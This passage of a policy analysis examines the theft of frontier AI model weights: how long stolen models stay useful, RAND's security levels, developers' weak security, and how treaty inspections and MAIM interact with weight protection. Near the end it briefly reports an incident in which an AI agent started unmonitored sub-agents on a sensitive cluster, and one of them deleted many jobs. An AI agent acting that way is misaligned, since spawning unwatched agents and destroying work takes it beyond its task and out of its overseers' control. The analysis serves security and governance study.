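All these measurements start from the day a closed model becomes public, but a thief inside a developer's network can take one before then. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November report for Axios, Mills (2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. The report is based on more than two dozen sources.

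In the simple model, this gives the thief a negative lag. If the stolen model is six months ahead of anything public, the thief leads the public frontier for six months, and free models need 10 to 14 months to catch up instead of four to eight. Nobody has published the real size of this lead, and it may vary widely between companies and over time. If developers kept their best models internal permanently, the lag in Raschka's charts could shrink to nothing while the value of a theft grew.

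Such a model might also be of little use to a thief. Mills's sources describe internal systems that their own developers have struggled to contain and control, and a thief would have to manage one without the people who trained it.

### Help with the next model

A stolen model can also speed up the thief's own research, so the lag grows by less than a month each month. How much it would help now is uncertain. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, so a thief who had been relying on them would notice an improvement.

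A thief could also use the weights to generate training data, and the victim couldn't cut off the supply. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's fleet, 300 chips running a stolen model of V3's size would take 25 hours to generate 28.8 billion tokens, the earlier estimate of how much output Alibaba allegedly took from Claude. The thief would see all of the model's reasoning and need no fraudulent accounts. The thief could then train a successor on this output, perhaps in a run as small as Kimi K2.5's.

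The victim's researchers can use the same model, however, and they usually have more chips to test their ideas on. So theft should help the thief overtake other followers more than it helps it gain on the victim. That changes if fleets of AI researchers start to do most of the research, because a stolen model might let a state start a fleet that it could not otherwise have started in time.

### A freeze on training

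Stolen models fall behind because others keep training better ones. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit this, so a stolen copy of the best model would remain one of the best for as long as the treaty lasted.

A freeze would also stop free models from catching up. If one had begun on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have stayed about 31 points behind Fable 5.2, apart from any gains from small amounts of post-training. Without a freeze, stealing a model gives the thief a four-to-eight-month advantage over anyone who downloads a free one, and a ten-year freeze could extend that advantage to ten years.

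The stolen copy might even overtake the original. The victim's chips are in declared facilities, so it would have to obey the draft's limit on further training of existing models, while a thief with a hidden cluster could exceed that limit. The argument that stolen models fall behind is therefore weakest under the scheme with the strictest limits on training, and a single successful theft matters more there than in a race.

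The stolen model would still lose value for some uses, such as hacking, because defenders could spend the years of the freeze repairing old software with models as good as the thief's. An agency that wanted the model for translation, analysis or weapons research would lose nothing.

### What the thief still lacks

The thief may still have too few chips to run many copies of the model. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With that split, China could run only about a seventh as many copies as the United States.

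Each newly stolen model may also need more hardware than the last. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, over four times as many as V3. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1,500 gigabytes, more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in 16 H100s. About 11 of the newer H200s would hold them. If closed models are growing in the same way, a thief who steals every six months will have to keep buying chips, and those purchases leave records.

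Published scores can also overstate what the stolen weights can do on their own. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 as a deployed system with fallbacks, so part of the result may come from things outside the weights. Kimi's largest recent gains were in long tasks in which the model runs programs and corrects its own mistakes. These tasks depend on surrounding software, which a thief who took only the weights would have to build and find people to maintain.

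Better chips should shorten a follower's lag, because they allow larger runs and more experiments, but other factors also affect it. American export controls don't keep chips from Amazon, yet on 3 December its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Moonshot's model. Amazon may have put less effort into catching up, and Moonshot may have gained from distillation, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much further behind Moonshot would be with worse chips.

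## Whether the proposals assume that weights are secure

A thief who wants to stay close to the best models has to break in every few months, and how often that works depends on the victim's security. How much a limit on training can achieve also depends on that security, because a rival who can copy the weights from a lawful training run has little need for an unlawful one. Of the main proposals for monitoring AI development, only one explicitly requires strong protection of weights as a condition of success.

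### What the proposals say

Before they turn to treaties, Scher and Thiergart write that the world might not need an international agreement if the United States kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security for weights. The US government could then regulate frontier AI at home without fearing that somebody else would develop it abroad, "at least in the short term".

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also asks governments to protect weights, but from "rogue actors". It uses the term to mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, which leaves out the great powers.

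| Proposal | What it says about protecting weights | Is the assumption stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | A US lead might suffice with export controls and "very strong cybersecurity around AI model weights" | Stated |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | States must "protect the model weights" of the most advanced systems from "rogue actors" | Partly |
| Baker and colleagues | Verification should guard "models, data, and code" against "unauthorized access, especially theft" | Partly |
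| Shavit | Weights may "be copied undetectably", a problem outside the design | Partly |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | The agreement "risks leaking sensitive information due to verification" | Unstated |

Baker and colleagues' requirement applies to the inspection system. States could use that system to check compliance with a cybersecurity rule, but without such a rule, a company with a badly defended network could pass every test of its chips and models. MIRI's draft treaty has no article on weight security. Sastry and colleagues assume that some weights may get out.

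A proposal can be useful without stating its assumption that weights are secure, as long as no government infers what a country's AI can do from a finding that the country did no large training run.

### RAND's five levels

The usual measure of this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published in 2024. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

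| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

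A developer at SL5 would have to keep its weights on an isolated network that very few people could reach, inspect devices routinely, and verify its hardware as well as its software. Nevo and colleagues thought this would take at least five years and require help from national security agencies.

At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, the 70 million chip-hours in a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million. According to the table, a state agency can get past SL3 with a $10 million operation, so stealing from a developer at that level is far cheaper than training, even before counting the research that the thief skips. Getting past SL4 might cost several times as much as the training run, but a state would pay that to get a model sooner or to get one it didn't know how to build.

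### Where developers stand

Anthropic has published more than most developers about its own security level. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter standard, ASL-3, which includes measures to protect weights from non-state attackers. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists controls against weight theft among the protections for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model.

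The company stated the limits more bluntly in its next risk report, in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the document, ASL-3 covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard needed to cover those attackers.

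Outside assessments agree. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) points out that this rating comes from two unnamed people. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic's own account is consistent with this, because SL3 covers insider threats and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders.

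International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI had reached OpenAI's private code during security testing. Weights should be harder to reach than code, since many more employees need the code. But the code would still help a thief run stolen weights well.

Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. These measures slow research, so a company that expects its rivals to skip them has a reason to delay. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require more of the companies. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise.

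Government help may not be enough to reach SL5, because the agencies have trouble protecting their own networks. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese intrusion into several American agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The hackers used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and can target many organisations at once.

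Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect, for reasons that also apply to its competitors. New data centres come from suppliers with uneven security, which gives attackers more places to try. AI models are getting better at attacking systems faster than defences are improving. And as developers check customers more closely and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. Stricter access rules that succeed in limiting distillation would therefore push the most capable copiers towards theft.

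### What the public record can show

No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The best-known official accusations, by NSA, CISA and FBI against six Chinese companies, concern distillation. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026), Google also reported in February 2026 more attempts to copy its models through ordinary access, but no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced, typically state-backed groups.

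Weights have leaked without any state involvement. In 2023, somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. People know about that leak because the leaker published the file, whereas an intelligence agency would keep stolen weights secret.

How much the silence is worth depends on how likely a theft would have been to come out. Let *p* be the probability of a theft that an analyst would have given beforehand, and *q* the chance that the public would have heard about it by now. After hearing nothing, the analyst should believe in a theft with probability:

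*p*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *pq*)

Suppose the analyst started at 30%. If victims notice half of such thefts and the public hears about 40% of those, then *q* is 20%, and the absence of public reports lowers the estimate only to about 26%. If *q* were 80%, the estimate would fall to 8%. These inputs are guesses, but a low *q* seems more realistic when the thief is a careful state.

Two incidents at Anthropic, both described on ai.rud.is, suggest that a developer might not notice a theft of weights right away. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies got hold of a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, a restricted model. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the model had been reachable for roughly two weeks. The contractors could question the model but did not reach its weights. In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent a task on a cluster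 with very sensitive resources, and the agent started further agents that no monitor was watching. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs, a sign that a thief copying weights would not leave.

A victim that notices a theft may not have to tell anyone, since California and New York require a report of stolen weights only after a death or injury. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights should count as a critical safety incident. That would raise *q* for thefts that the victim discovers. For thefts that the victim misses, the lack of any public sign would still be fair evidence that the weights were not taken by someone who would have sold or published them, but weak evidence that they were not taken by a patient intelligence service.

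### Inspectors who could take the weights

Being open about security carries risks even without foreign inspectors. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on weights, including caps on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. The public version leaves out caveats on six of them and doesn't identify which six. These omissions would give a thief less to work with, but they also make it harder for a foreign government to judge whether the weights are safe.

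Inspection makes the security of weights more important because the inspectors may work for the state most likely to steal the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to chips, so that state's employees could enter the buildings of a developer that admits it can't keep a determined state out.

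The risk that inspections pose to model weights depends on what inspectors check. They can count chips, measure power or limit connection speeds without access to any model. But the checks that could reveal a stolen model require the weights, and sharing them with inspectors creates a new way for them to leak. Without those checks, inspectors learn little about where a model came from.

Baker and colleagues take the danger seriously and include confidentiality in their design. They would vet every tap and sensor, and rely on technology that keeps operators' secrets from the inspectors. If that technology could withstand attack by a state, the conflict would mostly disappear.

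The verification technology is not ready, but Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about early agreements because physical access "can often substitute" for it. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely on the most intrusive inspections while developers' security is still at or below SL3, which makes the weights more vulnerable. They also warn that the protected part of existing chips, which they would use to test models, may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state.

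Early inspectors should probably check only chips, power and networking, and not examine weights until both sides have a test cluster they trust. In the meantime, a stolen model on a declared site could escape notice. For most developers, that risk seems more acceptable than giving a rival a second way to get every model in the scheme.

### The openings that MAIM relies on

Hendrycks and colleagues want weights protected, but MAIM depends on rival states being able to spy on and sabotage AI developers. A hacker who can read a developer's plans or disrupt its training run may well be able to copy its weights, and a defence that stops the copying may also stop the spying and sabotage.

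*Superintelligence Strategy* partly reconciles MAIM with secure weights by aiming to keep them only from terrorists and small pariah states. Security that only has to stop those groups can stay weak enough for a great power to get through. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, which is about where OpenAI and Anthropic are said to be now. MAIM could therefore work with present security, but a move to SL5 would remove much of the access it relies on.

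But smaller attackers are not always much less capable than major states. North Korea is a small pariah state by most definitions, and its hackers have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A defence that fails to stop Chinese intelligence may fail to stop North Korea's too. AI tools that automate hacking narrow the gap further by giving smaller groups access to state-like methods.

Another answer would be to distinguish what a rival needs to see from what it could steal. Spies can learn a project's size and purpose without touching the weights, and a missile can destroy a data centre even if its network is isolated. Hendrycks and colleagues also want agreed transparency into data centres, which could replace some of the spying. Deterrence could therefore survive strong weight security in some form, but states would first lose its mildest tool, quietly corrupting a training run. They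 would then have to choose between doing nothing and attacking power lines or buildings. That makes MAIM more dangerous to use, and its threats harder to believe before there is an emergency.

If the choice is between securing the weights and preserving the chance for covert sabotage, securing them looks right even for someone who accepts MAIM's reasoning. Poor security constantly exposes all of a developer's models to any capable thief, while the chance for sabotage matters only in the rare case where a state would use it. A supporter of MAIM might answer that this rare case is the one that ends in catastrophe. This is a serious objection, but it assumes that the intruders would use their access to stop the dangerous project rather than start their own.

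### Keeping the weights in one data centre

Scher and Thiergart suggest reconciling security with oversight by keeping a model's weights in one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. Defenders would have one perimeter to guard, and monitors would know where every copy was. This also fits RAND's advice to gather weights onto a small number of tightly controlled systems.

The first obstacle is that a very popular model may not fit in one place. Serving Google's present traffic with a model ten times the size of V3 would take around 3,100 megawatts, or three sites like New Carlisle, the largest AI data centre now operating. Even if the model did fit, its operator would want a second site in case the first lost power. Large customers and foreign governments also ask for models that run in their own countries.

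The plan is much better suited to a model that its developer keeps for internal use. Its users already work for the company, and even a large fleet of research agents might fit on one site. These are also the models a thief would most want. The main drawback is that researchers would have to work with the weights on the site or through a narrow connection.

In theory, a single site would also help MAIM, because an attack on one remote building would destroy the model if the only copies were there. But the developer would see that risk and want a backup elsewhere, and rivals might be tempted to strike early because one attack could destroy so much.

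If only the developer's own government does the monitoring, other countries have to trust its word. If foreign inspectors take part, they get access to a building that holds everything worth stealing, and the confidentiality problem is at its worst. As a compromise, the host government could guard the weights while foreign inspectors watch the cables, using equipment that both sides have examined. The inspectors could then check that nothing as large as a model had left the building, without reading the data.

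This arrangement would be more practical under a ban on large training runs. Isolation slows research, which is a serious drawback in a race but matters much less when nobody may train a successor. MIRI's draft could therefore add a duty to secure existing models, which would burden developers less than it would today. The duty would have to start before the ban, because guards around a data centre can't retrieve a copy stolen while the developer was still at SL3.
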